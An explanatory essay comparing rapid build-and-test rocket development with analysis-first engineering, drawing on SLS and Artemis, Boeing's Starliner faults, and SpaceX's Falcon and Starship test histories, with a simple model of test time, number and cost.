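# Rapid Build-and-Test Hardware Iteration versus Analysis-First Engineering

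## The two approaches and the question between them

Aerospace engineers develop new rockets and spacecraft in two broad ways. In analysis-first development, they settle requirements, do the calculations and test components before the first complete vehicle flies, and they expect that vehicle to succeed. In build-and-test development, they make prototypes early, fly them knowing some will fail, and change the next one according to what broke. SpaceX developed its Falcon rockets largely by build-and-test and is developing Starship, a much larger rocket, the same way. NASA's Space Launch System, the rocket for its Artemis Moon missions, and Boeing's Starliner crew capsule come from the analysis-first tradition.

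The best-known official comparison comes from the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which has reviewed NASA's safety performance since 1968 and must report every year, according to NASA's *Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel* page. The panel had an unusual chance to compare the two approaches because NASA's Commercial Crew Program had hired both SpaceX and Boeing to carry astronauts to the International Space Station, SpaceX in Crew Dragon and Boeing in Starliner. In a passage that Quartz quoted and dated to 2019, the panel described SpaceX as "rapidly iterating through a build-test-learn approach" and Boeing as making "an initial investment in engineering studies and analysis" so that the design would be mature before anyone built and tested hardware. The passage probably comes from the panel's report on 2018, which NASA (2019) announced on 8 February 2019, because the report on 2019 did not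 come out until the following January.

Panel members treated neither method as the correct one. In 2015 they had praised the companies' differing philosophies, advantages and risks, according to NASASpaceflight's *ASAP on board with Commercial Crew's diversified portfolio* (2015).

Quartz used software terms for the contrast, calling Boeing "waterfall" and SpaceX "agile", but warned that neither label quite fits. *Waterfall* means working in a line from requirements through design to finished hardware. *Agile Systems Engineering for sub-CubeSat scale spacecraft* (2022) adds finer distinctions. In a *stage-gate* process, managers review a project at fixed points and decide whether it continues. *Incremental* development means delivering distinct parts of a design one at a time, while *iterative* development means repeatedly refining the complete system, applying the lessons of each cycle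 to the next. Build-and-test is iterative in this sense, whereas a team working incrementally can spend years finishing the engine, then the tanks, then the guidance computer, without ever revising the whole.

### The hardware and the tests

Most rockets that reach orbit are stacks of two or more stages. The booster, at the bottom, has the most powerful engines and lifts everything else through the thick lower atmosphere. After a few minutes it runs low on propellant and drops away, and the upper stage fires its own engines to carry the payload to orbit. If the booster fails, the flight usually ends before the upper stage fires, so engineers learn nothing about the upper stage from that flight.

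A prototype is a vehicle that engineers build to learn from, and it need not be able to do the final job. In 2020 SpaceX flew a full-sized Starship prototype to five hundred feet (Ansar and Flyvbjerg, *How to Solve Big Problems*, 2022). A team can learn about engine control and landing from a flight like that, but not about returning from orbit.

In a static fire, the crew holds the vehicle or stage to the ground and runs its engines. They can see how the engines start, how propellant flows and how the structure responds to vibration, without the changing loads of flight. According to Ansar and Flyvbjerg, SpaceX ran the first full-duration firing of its Falcon 9 in November 2008, about a year and a half before the rocket flew.

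A qualification test is harsher, with engineers shaking, heating, pressurising or loading a part beyond anything they expect in service to show that the design is acceptable for flight. The results support certification, NASA's formal acceptance of a vehicle for carrying its crews. In *Statement of Dr. Patricia Sanders* (2018), Sanders, the panel's chair, explained to Congress how certification works. The company and NASA agree on requirements, the company proves by test, analysis or other evidence that the hardware and software meet them, and every vehicle that flies afterwards must match the approved configuration.

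That last condition fits poorly with build-and-test. Certification assumes a known and fixed design, and a team that alters its vehicle after every flight has no such design until the changes stop. However, at the hearing published as the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *An Update on NASA Commercial Crew Systems Development* (2018), William Gerstenmaier, then NASA's head of human spaceflight, said that NASA must be ready to let a design change even after certification.

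Separately, a commercial operator needs a launch licence from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to launch a vehicle or bring one back. The licence is mainly meant to protect people and property outside the programme, so an operator can have one for a rocket that will very probably explode, provided the explosion would not harm them.

### Two ends of a range

No serious programme works purely by one method. At the 2018 hearing, Boeing and SpaceX described much of the same kind of work. Boeing's John Mulholland reported that a structural test article was more than halfway through its load and vibration tests, that the landing system had passed qualification, and that a propulsion module was nearly ready for hot firing. Boeing planned an escape test from the launch pad and one uncrewed flight before putting astronauts aboard. SpaceX's Hans Koenigsmann reported a pad escape test in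 2015, functional tests of the life-support system in 2016 and a first round of parachute qualification in December 2017. SpaceX also planned one uncrewed flight to the station before a crewed one.

The two capsules had different flight histories. SpaceX had already sent a cargo version of Dragon to orbit and back 14 times, on a rocket that had launched successfully 46 times. Starliner's rocket, the Atlas V, had completed 74 successful missions, but Starliner itself had never flown. By the time SpaceX had to satisfy NASA that it could carry crews, it had done much of its learning on cargo flights, which put no astronauts at risk.

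SpaceX also does a great deal of analysis. In September 2016 it lost a Falcon 9 on the pad during preparations for a static fire. Sanders told Congress that the investigators could not settle on a single most probable cause. They had several credible ones, all involving liquid oxygen trapped between a helium tank's inner liner and the composite fibre wound around it, where friction or something similar could ignite it. Engineers then reproduced a buckle in the liner on the ground and worked out which conditions caused it and trapped the oxygen. SpaceX changed how it loaded helium to avoid those conditions, accepted the remaining risk, and went back to launching satellites with the old tank. The standard of evidence was higher for flights carrying astronauts, so SpaceX redesigned the tank, and NASA began a test programme to learn how the new one behaved in very cold oxygen.

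Testing also cannot replace calculation when the safety target is strict enough. NASA required that the estimated chance of losing a crew on a 210-day station mission be no worse than 1 in 270. To show this with 95 per cent confidence through flights alone, a company would need roughly 800 missions in a row without a loss, assuming that flights are independent. So NASA and the companies used probabilistic risk assessment, which combines estimates for each hazard into an overall risk. Sanders warned against taking the resulting figure as the true risk, because new vehicles have so little test data. The panel found the method more useful for ranking dangers. It ranked space debris and parachutes highest for both capsules, and NASA and the companies responded with measures that included more parachute tests.

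Analysis-first programmes also encounter unexpected hardware faults, which their test-stand work is meant to find. In June 2018, the thrusters meant to carry Boeing's Starliner away from a failing rocket malfunctioned on a test stand, and propellant leaked. NASASpaceflight (2018) reported that the safety panel thought a redesign might follow.

The two approaches differ on when a complete vehicle first flies and whether its loss is an acceptable result. Hardly anyone objects to breaking components early, and engineers on both sides want to find faults early. *Reducing Rework by Applying Set-Based Practices Early in the Systems Engineering Process*, by Kennedy, Sobek and Kennedy, argues that rework late in a product's life costs far more than design work at the start. That is a reason to fly early if flying is the quickest way to expose the fault, though people often cite it in favor of analysis-first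 engineering. For much the same reason, a National Academies committee recommended early experiments in *Testing of Defense Systems in an Evolutionary Acquisition Environment* (2006), and said they could involve a component, a subsystem or the whole system.

Some evidence for flying whole vehicles early comes from small satellites. *Approaches to lowering the cost of large space telescopes* (2023) reports that fewer than 30 per cent of missions with CubeSats, satellites built from standard units about ten centimetres across, succeed fully, but that the rate rises significantly once a team has launched several. The paper's explanation is that flying a complete prototype improves both the design and the team's knowledge. That is plausible, but weak teams may also give up or lose funding after a first failure, which would raise the average among those who continue. CubeSats are also cheap, and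 *Agile Systems Engineering for sub-CubeSat scale spacecraft* argues that for large, safety-critical missions the traditional approach has a record of success and its overhead is easier to justify.

Risk tolerance is how likely and how large a loss an organisation will accept in order to learn sooner. It is only partly an engineering judgement. In OPB's *Failure is an option. Here's why some new space ventures go sideways* (2025), the space analyst Laura Forczyk says that public perception keeps NASA from breaking things and improving them as SpaceX does.

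For the same reason, comparing SpaceX with Boeing is a poor test of the two approaches. NASA officials told reporters in 2020 that they had perhaps taken Boeing's systems engineering for granted and watched SpaceX, the newer firm, more closely. (*Systems engineering* is the work of making sure that all the parts of a system work together safely and at a reasonable cost.) Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Boeing committed to Starliner-1 launch despite unclear timeline* (2026) reports that NASA later investigated Starliner's crewed test flight and blamed both its own hands-off contract and inadequate systems engineering at Boeing. These findings describe analysis-first development done badly, so they are weak evidence about how the method performs when it is done well.

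### Time, number and cost

Popular accounts tend to call build-and-test "faster" and "cheaper" without elaborating. Ansar and Flyvbjerg, who study large projects, do something similar when they judge NASA slower than SpaceX both to reach the market and to iterate. One of their examples is NASA's Mars Observer probe, which took 17 years to plan and develop and cost more than $1.3 billion in 2000 prices. Those figures measure two separate things, time and cost, and neither measures how often NASA ran tests.

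They also date the first successful launch of Falcon 1, SpaceX's first rocket, to March 2006, less than four years after the company began. The March 2006 launch was the first attempt, and it failed. SpaceX reached orbit on the fourth attempt, in September 2008. The error is small, but it shows how the word "fast" can hide the difference between the time to a first flight, which was short, and the time to reach orbit, which took three more launches.

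It helps to keep three quantities apart:

- **The time between tests.** For full vehicles this is the cadence, measured here as the days from one flight to the next.
- **The number of tests needed.** This depends on the goal. Falcon 1 needed four flights to reach orbit once; a vehicle for astronauts has to meet a far stricter standard.
- **The cost of each test.** It includes the vehicle, if it does not come back, and also the work of the launch crew, damage to the pad and whatever the failure costs in reputation.

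If a programme makes its first flight at time *F* and needs *N* flights in total, with an average of *t* days between them, it finishes at *F* + (*N* − 1) × *t*. If each flight costs *c*, the flights cost *N* × *c* in total, on top of what the organisation spends on design and facilities. Analysis-first teams accept a later *F* and spend more on design in the hope of a very small *N*, while build-and-test teams accept a larger *N* and try to keep *t* and *c* low.

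A hypothetical rocket programme needs ten flights, 60 days apart, at $100 million each. The flights take 540 days from first to last and cost $1 billion. Halving the number of flights cuts the time to 240 days and the cost to $500 million. Halving the interval between flights cuts the time to 270 days but leaves the cost at $1 billion. Halving the price of each flight cuts the cost to $500 million but leaves the time at 540 days. A newspaper could describe any of these changes as making rocket development twice as efficient.

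Suppose that the organisation gets designers, human or machine, with much more design intelligence, meaning skill at choosing, calculating and correcting a design. They could reduce the number of flights by catching faults on paper that would otherwise have to be found in flight. How far they could reduce it is an open question, because it depends on how many faults can be found only through physical tests. The investigators of the 2016 explosion, for example, had to buckle real tanks before they knew which conditions were dangerous. Better designers could also lower the cost of each test by designing a vehicle that is simpler to build.

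The interval is harder to predict. If engineers need 20 days to correct a design while the factory spends 60 days building the next vehicle alongside them, instant corrections save no time, because the factory's work is the critical path, the chain of tasks that determines the finishing date. But if the factory cannot start until the correction is ready, instant corrections shorten the interval from 80 days to 60. An AI that only designs, and does not build, test, fund or approve hardware, is the extreme case of the better designer. How much it would speed up a programme depends on which of the three quantities limits the programme and how much of that quantity is design work.

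## How an analysis-first programme reaches its first flight

In an analysis-first programme, the years before the first flight follow a set order of work, with reviews along the way at which people look for mistakes while they are still cheap to fix. NASA makes the order compulsory for its own projects, although managers can tailor it to a project's size and risk, and contractors have to follow it only as far as their contracts require. In its current systems engineering rule, NASA (2023) lists about twenty kinds of review, one of which deals with disposing of the spacecraft. These are the main steps before a first flight:

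| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Mistakes it should catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements review | The mission's goals | Numbered requirements, each with a way to check it | Building the wrong thing; teams with conflicting assumptions |
| Preliminary design review | Requirements and an outline design | An approved design and a plan for testing it | A concept that cannot meet the requirements |
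| Structural and thermal analysis | Drawings, expected loads and temperatures | Safety margins for each part | Parts that are too weak, too heavy or too hot |
| Critical design review | Detailed drawings and calculations | Permission to build flight hardware | Drawings that contradict each other; parts nobody can make |
| Component qualification | Samples of the finished part | The limits within which the part may fly | Wrong calculations and weak designs |
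| Integrated ground tests | Qualified parts and flight software | Evidence that the parts work together | Faults where one part meets another |
| Flight readiness review | Test records and unsolved problems | A decision to fly and a list of accepted risks | Unfinished work; problems that only one team knows about |

After the preliminary review, the design becomes a *baseline*, which nobody may change without formal approval. The 2023 rule added a requirement that the team settle its plans for assembling the parts and checking the result by this review. The previous version required the results of the checks but didn't say when the plan for them was due. Planning early helps because a test may need a laboratory or a spare part that the project can't afford later.

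Structural analysis starts from the largest load that engineers expect a part to carry in flight. They multiply it by a safety factor, usually 1.4 against breaking for NASA's metal structures, and the part has to be at least that strong. The margin is whatever strength remains:

margin = strength ÷ (safety factor × expected load) − 1

If a strut will carry at most 100 kilonewtons, it has to survive 140, a safety factor of 1.4. A strut that breaks at 154 has a margin of 154 ÷ 140 − 1, or 10 per cent. The safety factor allows for uneven metal, imperfect welds and errors in the estimated load. Engineers cannot just use a factor of 3, because every extra kilogram of upper stage means a kilogram less of payload. Thermal analysts similarly calculate how hot and how cold each part will get in the worst mix of sunlight, shadow and heat from nearby engines. Neither calculation protects against a load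 or heat source that it leaves out.

Qualification tests check the calculations against real hardware. In December 2019, NASA and Boeing loaded a test copy of the Space Launch System's hydrogen tank until it split, at more than 2.6 times the load they expected in flight. But such tests cover only the conditions that engineers choose. Don McErlean, a member of the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, said in 2018 that NASA certifies a design for a given range of operations, and that engineers have to re-examine the data if the vehicle goes well outside it. According to NASASpaceflight, McErlean raised this only for completeness, since it did not seem to be a problem for either crew capsule at the time. It later became a serious problem for Starliner.

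Engineers run integrated tests to find faults in how parts work together, since parts that work on their own can still fail when combined. Software teams run the flight code through a simulated mission, ideally on the real flight computers. Rocket teams fire a complete stage, and later hold a *wet dress rehearsal*, in which they load the propellants and count down without launching. The flight readiness review comes last and adds no new measurements. Managers decide which remaining problems they can accept, so the review depends on engineers voicing their doubts and on managers describing the risks accurately.

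### Why late changes are expensive

Suppose engineers find during integrated testing that a valve needs a stronger spring, a correction that might have taken an afternoon at the preliminary design stage. The new valve is heavier and vibrates differently, so someone has to recalculate the loads on its bracket and perhaps retest the bracket. The valve also draws more current, which affects the wiring and the power supply. By now all of these parts have approved drawings and qualification records. Technicians may have to take much of the vehicle apart to reach them, then repeat the tests on everything they disturbed.

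A NASA study, *Error Cost Escalation Through the Project Life Cycle*, used three methods to estimate how quickly the cost of fixing an error rises. If an error in the requirements costs 1 unit to fix while the team is writing them, it costs 3 to 8 units during design, 7 to 16 during manufacturing, 21 to 78 during integration and testing, and 29 to more than 1,500 once the system is in operation. The study assumed a large, complex spacecraft, with the approvals and expensive hardware that go with one, though people often cite figures like these as if they applied to all engineering. A team that expects to lose its prototype can put the correction into the next one, so its costs probably rise much less steeply.

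### The Space Launch System

Congress ordered the Space Launch System (SLS) in 2010 and wanted it ready by the end of 2016. Its core stage is 65 metres tall and has four engines, with a solid-fuel booster on either side. A smaller upper stage sends the Orion crew capsule towards the Moon.

The biggest ground test was a static fire of the complete core stage at NASA's Stennis Space Center in Mississippi. On 16 January 2021 the engines lit for a planned run of about eight minutes, but shut down after 67 seconds because a hydraulic reading in one engine's steering system had crossed a limit. Nothing had broken. NASA had set the limit tighter than a launch required because it intended to fly the same stage and had no spare. This caution ended the test before the engineers could learn most of what they wanted from it. A second attempt on 18 March ran for the full eight minutes.

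Hydrogen leaks at the launch pad interrupted rehearsals in 2022 and stopped a launch attempt that September. Liquid hydrogen is hard to contain because its molecules are very small and it boils at −253 °C, a temperature at which many seals shrink and stiffen. SLS first flew on 16 November 2022, almost six years late, on the Artemis I mission, which sent an uncrewed Orion around the Moon and back.

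The flight succeeded, but it exposed a fault that ground tests had missed. Pieces of charred material broke away from Orion's heat shield during re-entry because gas inside the material could not escape. NASA spent about two years investigating before it decided to keep the shield's design and change the next capsule's path through the atmosphere.

NASA's inspector general estimated in 2022 that each of the first four Artemis missions would cost about $4.1 billion, excluding development. The rocket accounted for about $2.2 billion of that, and Orion and the ground systems for the rest. Congress has since provided $4.1 billion for the two rockets that will launch Artemis IV and V, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Makes a “Course Correction” for the Artemis Program* (2026). That is roughly $2 billion per rocket, close to the inspector general's estimate.

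Old faults recurred when NASA prepared to launch its first crew on SLS in early 2026. The Space Review's *Accelerating Artemis* (2026) reports that hydrogen leaks similar to those of 2022 cut short the first wet dress rehearsal. Workers replaced seals, and a second rehearsal went well enough for managers to announce on 20 February that they hoped to launch on 6 March. Overnight, helium stopped flowing in the upper stage, a problem similar to one before Artemis I. NASA had to return the rocket to its assembly building, where engineers traced the fault to a dislodged seal in a connector, NASASpaceflight (2026) reports.

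Artemis II launched on 1 April 2026. Its four astronauts flew around the Moon and splashed down on 10 April, and NASA (2026) reported that the entry, descent and landing systems had performed as designed. SLS carried people on only its second flight, which is the benefit that analysis-first engineers hope to get from their preparation, but that flight came 1,232 days after Artemis I.

### Fewer versions and more launches

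In late February, while the rocket was back in its building, NASA administrator Jared Isaacman announced a new plan for Artemis. NASA would aim to launch SLS about every ten months and would keep the rocket close to its existing form instead of moving to two more powerful versions. Artemis III, previously planned as the first landing, would stay in Earth orbit in 2027 and practise docking with one or both of the commercial Moon landers. The first landing would follow on Artemis IV in 2028.

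Isaacman blamed the repeated faults on the long gap between launches. He argued that teams that launch every three years lose their skills and "muscle memory", and that changing the rocket between flights makes the problem worse. "We don't want to turn every one of them into a work of art," he said. Wayne Hale, a former Space Shuttle programme manager, agreed, telling SpacePolicyOnline that the NASA Advisory Council had for years recommended at least one launch a year to keep the launch and mission control teams in practice.

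This is plausible, but two launch campaigns are not much evidence. Hydrogen leaks also grounded the Shuttle for months in 1990, when its crews were launching several times a year. The leaks on SLS may have returned mainly because the seals and connectors were much the same. Even then, a higher flight rate would help, because engineers would find out within months whether a repair had worked.

NASA's associate administrator, Amit Kshatriya, made a related argument for sticking to one design. He said that changing the configuration after so few flights would mean "too much learning left on the table" (NASA, 2026). Two flights of the same rocket give engineers some idea of what is normal for it. If they replace the upper stage, much of what they know about the old one no longer applies.

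NASA has to replace the upper stage anyway, because the current one is out of production. It has chosen the Centaur V, the upper stage of the commercial Vulcan rocket. In *What Comes Next for Artemis?* (2026), published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, Clayton Swope points out that the Centaur V is not certified to carry people and that the existing version would collapse under Orion's weight. He also notes that NASA has only one place to stack an SLS. Stacking for Artemis II began in March 2025, about 13 months before launch, so a ten-month cadence will require faster ground work as well as a stable design.

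The new plan also shows that late changes can be expensive. NASA had been paying for a second mobile launch tower to fit the larger upper stage it has now cancelled. NASASpaceflight reports that the tower was about 90 per cent complete and had cost more than $1 billion.

### Starliner's software

Boeing's Starliner first flew, without a crew, on 20 December 2019. The capsule should have set its clock from the Atlas V rocket during the final countdown, when the rocket's computers had the correct mission time, but a coding error made it copy a value from hours earlier. The clock was 11 hours off, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Boeing Working Through Starliner Fixes, Not Ready to Set Next Launch Date*, and after leaving the rocket the capsule skipped the engine firing that should have put it into a stable orbit. Controllers had trouble with the radio link, and by the time they sent the command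 themselves, the capsule had used too much propellant to reach the space station.

Boeing and the rocket's maker had simulated the launch together, but they ended the simulation when the capsule separated. The missed engine firing was due about half an hour after liftoff. In Spaceflight Now's *Boeing says thorough testing would have caught Starliner software problems*, Boeing programme manager John Mulholland said running the test "a number of minutes longer" would have uncovered the error. Boeing had tested the mission in "chunks" because a single run from launch to docking takes more than 25 hours. Mulholland denied that anyone had taken shortcuts and said the team had not recognised how much depended on the clock.

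While Starliner was in orbit, engineers searched the rest of the software and found a more dangerous error. Before re-entry, the capsule drops its service module, which holds most of its thrusters. The module's controller then needs its own map of thrusters and valves, but Boeing had loaded only the map for the whole spacecraft. With the wrong map, the module could have hit the capsule after separation and damaged its heat shield. When Boeing tested this software before the flight, the real controller was in New Mexico for thruster firings, so Boeing used an emulator in its place, which also had the wrong map. Engineers found the error by rerunning the sequence with the real controller back in the laboratory, and they sent up a correction before landing.

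NASA and Boeing's joint review of Starliner's Orbital Flight Test ended with 80 recommendations. NASASpaceflight's *NASA and Boeing Complete Starliner Orbital Flight Test Investigation* (2020) lists 21 on testing and simulation and 35 on processes and operations, but only seven on software changes. The reviewers called for an end-to-end test before every flight, and NASA reported that Boeing ran a multi-day mission rehearsal before the crewed flight.

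### Starliner's thrusters

The thruster faults lasted longer. NASASpaceflight (2026) lists ten thruster failures on the 2019 flight, when the clock error made the thrusters fire too much. In August 2021, during preparations for the second uncrewed flight, 13 of 24 oxidiser valves stuck shut, and Boeing had to replace the whole service module. When that flight took place in May 2022, three more thrusters failed.

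Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams flew on Starliner in June 2024. As they approached the station, five thrusters failed and the capsule temporarily lost full control of its movement. Controllers and crew recovered four of the thrusters and docked. NASA eventually brought the capsule home empty, and another thruster failed during the return, this time in the crew module. According to the investigators' report, which NASA published in February 2026, one more failure on the same axis would have killed anyone aboard. The Space Review's *We failed them* describes the report in detail.

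The investigators thought the five failures most probably happened because some of the oxidiser had turned to vapour and Teflon seals in the valves had deformed and restricted its flow. SpaceQ (2026) reports that they found manual piloting had not specifically contributed. R&D World, however, had attributed the overheating partly to repeated firing under manual control. The root cause was still unknown when the report came out, according to Aerospace America.

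Even before the 2019 flight, however, tests had shown engineers that the thrusters might get hotter than their qualification limits. NASA accepted the risk for the crewed flight without resolving the problem. Isaacman said that investigators of the earlier flights had often stopped at the immediate cause or accepted a fault as unexplained.

The 2026 investigators also described the pressure on the people involved. For 41 months over five years, the programme was within six months of a scheduled launch date. Some interviewees felt that NASA had to prove the capsule unsafe, when Boeing should have had to prove it safe. The third root cause the investigators named, alongside NASA's hands-off contract and Boeing's weak systems engineering, was that NASA wanted two working crew vehicles so much that it accepted more risk to get them.

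### Testing, analysis or management?

The clock error was a failure of analysis. A slightly longer simulation would have caught it, but Boeing stopped the simulation early because nobody had understood what the clock controlled. The thruster map error was closer to a management failure. Boeing ran a test, but two teams needed the same controller, so the software team used a faulty substitute.

Engineers could in principle have found another serious fault without a test, by tracing the pipes and valves on a drawing. NASA requires Starliner to be able to leave orbit even after two failures in its propulsion system, and the design had lacked that ability since early development, but engineers noticed only shortly before the crewed launch. The helium leaks of 2024, in seven of the service module's eight manifolds, came at least partly from seals that the oxidiser degrades. I expect a longer test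 of the seal material in oxidiser vapour would have given a warning.

The thruster problems began in analysis and qualification, where engineers misjudged how hot the thrusters would get and tested them too gently. By 2024 managers had ground tests and failures from two flights to go on, and they still launched a crew. More flights would not have helped much while investigators kept stopping before they found the cause. The investigators also recommended recording flight data at higher rates to make faults easier to diagnose.

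The SLS leaks are harder to classify. The rehearsals caught them before launch, as they were supposed to. But NASA had three years between missions and failed to prevent the leaks from coming back. The cause could be the design, the maintenance or the lost practice that Isaacman blames.

### The case for getting it right first time

Defenders of analysis-first engineering can point to spacecraft that nobody can prototype repeatedly. The James Webb Space Telescope cost about $10 billion and works about 1.5 million kilometres from Earth, where no crew can repair it. It had to unfold a sunshield the size of a tennis court, and more than 300 parts had no backup. A prototype flight would have cost a large share of the telescope's price. Engineers therefore folded and unfolded the hardware on the ground and tested the optics in a giant vacuum chamber. They launched once, in December 2021, and everything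 deployed.

The Hubble Space Telescope shows the risk of doing the same work carelessly. NASA launched it in 1990 with a main mirror that its makers had polished to the wrong shape because a measuring device was out of adjustment. Cruder instruments had shown the error, but the makers dismissed those results, and nobody ran an end-to-end test of the optics. Astronauts could install corrective optics in 1993 only because Hubble orbited within reach of the Shuttle.

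This argument is weaker for SLS, which NASA intends to build and fly repeatedly, although carrying a crew is a good reason for caution on any rocket. It is strongest for a spacecraft like Webb. In 2018, after a test that exposed part of the telescope to launch-level noise, technicians found that screws and washers had come off the sunshield's covers. The repair added to an already long delay, but technicians could still reach the spacecraft to tighten the replacements.

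## How SpaceX builds and flies prototypes

When SpaceX launches a Starship, it usually has the next one nearly finished and parts of several more on the factory floor. If a vehicle is lost, the company loses money and time but still has another to fly, whereas NASA had no second Webb telescope to launch if the first one failed.

Starship stands 124 metres tall. Its booster, Super Heavy, has 33 methane-burning Raptor engines, and the upper stage, or ship, has six more. The ship also has a heat shield, because SpaceX wants to recover and reuse both stages. The company has flown three major versions of the rocket, or blocks, called V1, V2 and V3.

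### From one flight to the next

SpaceX builds several vehicles at once. Suppose a ship takes 180 days to build and the factory finishes one every 45 days. Four ships are then in production at any moment, ranging from barely begun to almost complete. When a flight exposes a fault, SpaceX has to decide for each of the four whether to repair it, fly it with the fault, or scrap it.

Before a vehicle flies, technicians fill its tanks with liquid nitrogen, which is about as cold as the real propellants but cannot burn, and raise the pressure. If the tanks hold, they load propellant and fire the engines with the vehicle held down, a test called a static fire. SpaceX runs these tests on the vehicles it plans to fly, and it sometimes loses one. In June 2025 a ship exploded on its test stand, which delayed Flight 10 by about two months. Later that year a test wrecked the booster meant for Flight 12,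 and SpaceX flew the next booster in the series instead.

The countdown also serves as a test. On 16 July 2026 the engines for Flight 13 lit and then shut down with the rocket still on the pad. SpaceX worked on the engines and launched eight days later.

Most of the vehicles have ended up in the sea, often in pieces, so SpaceX learns mostly from the measurements and video they transmit during flight. The ship sends these through Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet network, which can keep working during re-entry, when hot gas around a spacecraft often blocks radio signals. On Flight 12 the ship released two modified satellites that filmed it in space and inspected its heat shield. Because no one was aboard, engineers could also leave heat-shield tiles off in chosen places on Flights 6 and 11 to see how the ship would hold up.

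The heat shield is an example of how a fault leads to a change. On Flight 4, in June 2024, hot gas burned through part of a flap, one of the four moving surfaces that steer the ship as it falls. The next ship already had its heat shield, but SpaceX says technicians spent more than 12,000 hours replacing it with newer tiles and a backup layer underneath. A flap was still damaged on Flight 5, but less than before. A better fix was to make the forward flaps smaller and move them out of the worst of the heat, but that changed the ship's structure, so it had to wait for V2.

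Test failures have led to hundreds of design changes, according to *SpaceX spending on Starship tops 15 billion*, a Reuters report in The Standard on SpaceX's IPO filing.

### Steel and a production line

SpaceX first planned to make Starship from carbon fibre but switched to stainless steel around the end of 2018. Elon Musk, the company's founder, said soon afterwards that carbon fibre cost about $135 a kilogram and steel about $3. A ship would need less carbon fibre than steel, but the right kind of steel makes up for some of its extra weight because it gets stronger at the temperature of liquid oxygen and withstands more heat than carbon fibre.

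Raw material is a small part of a rocket's cost, and the time saved by using steel is probably worth more than the savings on material. To make a large carbon-fibre tank, workers lay the fibre over a mould and harden the resin with heat, and a new shape may need a new mould. With steel, welders form coils into rings nine metres across and stack the rings into tanks. They can move a bracket by cutting it off and welding it on elsewhere. SpaceX built its early prototypes in tents and in the open air.

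SpaceX also needs many engines. Each flight uses 39, and the first 15 flights used up more than 500 new ones because SpaceX had reflown only two boosters by November 2026. The SLS core stage needs four, and for the first missions NASA took them from the retired Space Shuttle. A programme that gets its engines that way cannot fly five times a year, even if its managers are willing to lose rockets.

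A production line can also make design changes harder. Hans Koenigsmann, a former SpaceX vice president, told Reuters that building a factory before settling the product is risky, because "every change on the rocket has a change on the factory now too". A redesign can also make half-built ships obsolete. SpaceX partly avoids these problems by saving its largest changes for a new block, such as V3, which Charlie Cox, its director of Starship engineering, called "basically a clean-sheet design of the ship". Starship did not fly for seven months before V3 was ready, the longest pause between flights so far.

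### Falcon 1 and the Falcon 9 landings

SpaceX had far less to spend when it began. It launched Falcon 1, a small rocket with a single main engine, from an island in the Pacific. The first three launches failed. The first rocket, in March 2006, fell back within a minute. The second, in March 2007, reached space but not orbit. The third, in August 2008, failed when its stages collided after separating.

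The fourth Falcon 1 reached orbit on 28 September 2008, eight weeks after the third failed. SpaceX could try again so quickly because it had the parts for another rocket and the fix was simply to wait longer between shutting down the first-stage engine and separating the stages. It had little money left for a fifth attempt, and Musk has said that another failure would have put the company out of business.

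The next rocket, Falcon 9, gave SpaceX a much cheaper way to experiment. Customers had paid for each launch, and at that time every rocket company discarded its boosters in the sea. Once a Falcon 9 booster had released the upper stage, it had done its job for the customer, and SpaceX could use the leftover propellant to practise landing it. If the booster crashed, the company lost little, because it had already planned to lose the booster.

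SpaceX had practised short, low, slow hops with a test vehicle in Texas. On Falcon 9 missions, it could practise with boosters falling from the edge of space. In September 2013 a booster relit its engines on the way down but hit the water hard. Another came down gently on the sea in April 2014, during a cargo flight for NASA. In January and April 2015 boosters reached a floating platform and crashed on it. SpaceX landed one at Cape Canaveral on 21 December 2015, a few minutes before the upper stage began releasing its 11 satellites. In March 2017 it launched a used booster for the first time.

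The landing experiments reduced how much cargo the rocket could carry, because landing legs add weight and propellant saved for landing cannot lift cargo. A crash could also damage the landing platform. When a satellite was too heavy to leave enough propellant for landing, SpaceX left the legs off and discarded the booster as before. Still, NASA could pay for these flights without accepting build-and-test for its own cargo, because the booster tried to land only after the cargo was safely on its way.

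This worked only for landing. SpaceX could not experiment as freely with the climb to orbit, because a failure then would destroy the customer's satellite. It also could not start Starship this way, since nobody would put a valuable satellite on a rocket that had never flown.

### Hops and landing attempts, 2019 to 2021

Starhopper, the first Starship vehicle to leave the ground, was a squat steel tank on legs with one Raptor engine. In April 2019 SpaceX fired it twice while tethers held it down. It rose 20 metres in July and 150 metres in August, after which SpaceX retired it and used it as a water tank.

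Full-sized ships proved difficult to build. Between November 2019 and May 2020, SpaceX lost four on the ground, three in pressure tests and one after a static fire. SN5 (SN stands for *serial number*) flew to 150 metres in August 2020, and SN6 did the same in September.

The next flights tested an unusual way of landing. A returning ship falls on its side, like a skydiver, so that the air slows it down and saves propellant. About 500 metres above the ground it relights its engines, swings upright and lands. To try this, SpaceX flew ships to 10 kilometres or a little higher without a booster:

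| Ship | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SN8 | 9 December 2020 | Fell and turned upright as planned, then landed too fast and exploded |
| SN9 | 2 February 2021 | Hit the pad after an engine failed to start |
| SN10 | 3 March 2021 | Landed upright but hard, and exploded eight minutes later |
| SN11 | 30 March 2021 | Broke up before landing |
| SN15 | 5 May 2021 | Landed and survived |

SpaceX began building SN12, SN13 and SN14 but never flew them. Musk said SN15 had hundreds of improvements, and flying the older design again would have taught the engineers less. Because SpaceX builds several ships at once, it sometimes has to scrap half-built ones.

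These flights let SpaceX work on one problem before the booster and launch tower were ready. The same turn worked three years later on Flight 4, when a ship falling from space splashed down under control despite its burned flap.

### Flights 1 to 15

The complete rocket first flew nearly two years after SN15 landed. All 15 of its flights so far have started from Starbase, SpaceX's site on the Texas coast.

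| Flight | Date | Block of ship | Main aims | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 April 2023 | V1 | Clear the pad; if possible, send the ship most of the way round the Earth | Engines failed and the rocket spun out of control before the stages separated; heavy damage to the pad |
| 2 | 18 November 2023 | V1 | Separate the stages by lighting the ship's engines first, known as hot staging | Stages separated; SpaceX then lost both |
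| 3 | 14 March 2024 | V1 | Run the ship's engines for the full time; move propellant between tanks; re-enter | Ship reached its planned path but broke up in re-entry; booster lost just above the sea |
| 4 | 6 June 2024 | V1 | Bring both stages down gently on water | Both did so; ship had a badly damaged flap |
| 5 | 13 October 2024 | V1 | Catch the booster at the launch tower | First booster catch; ship splashed down on target |
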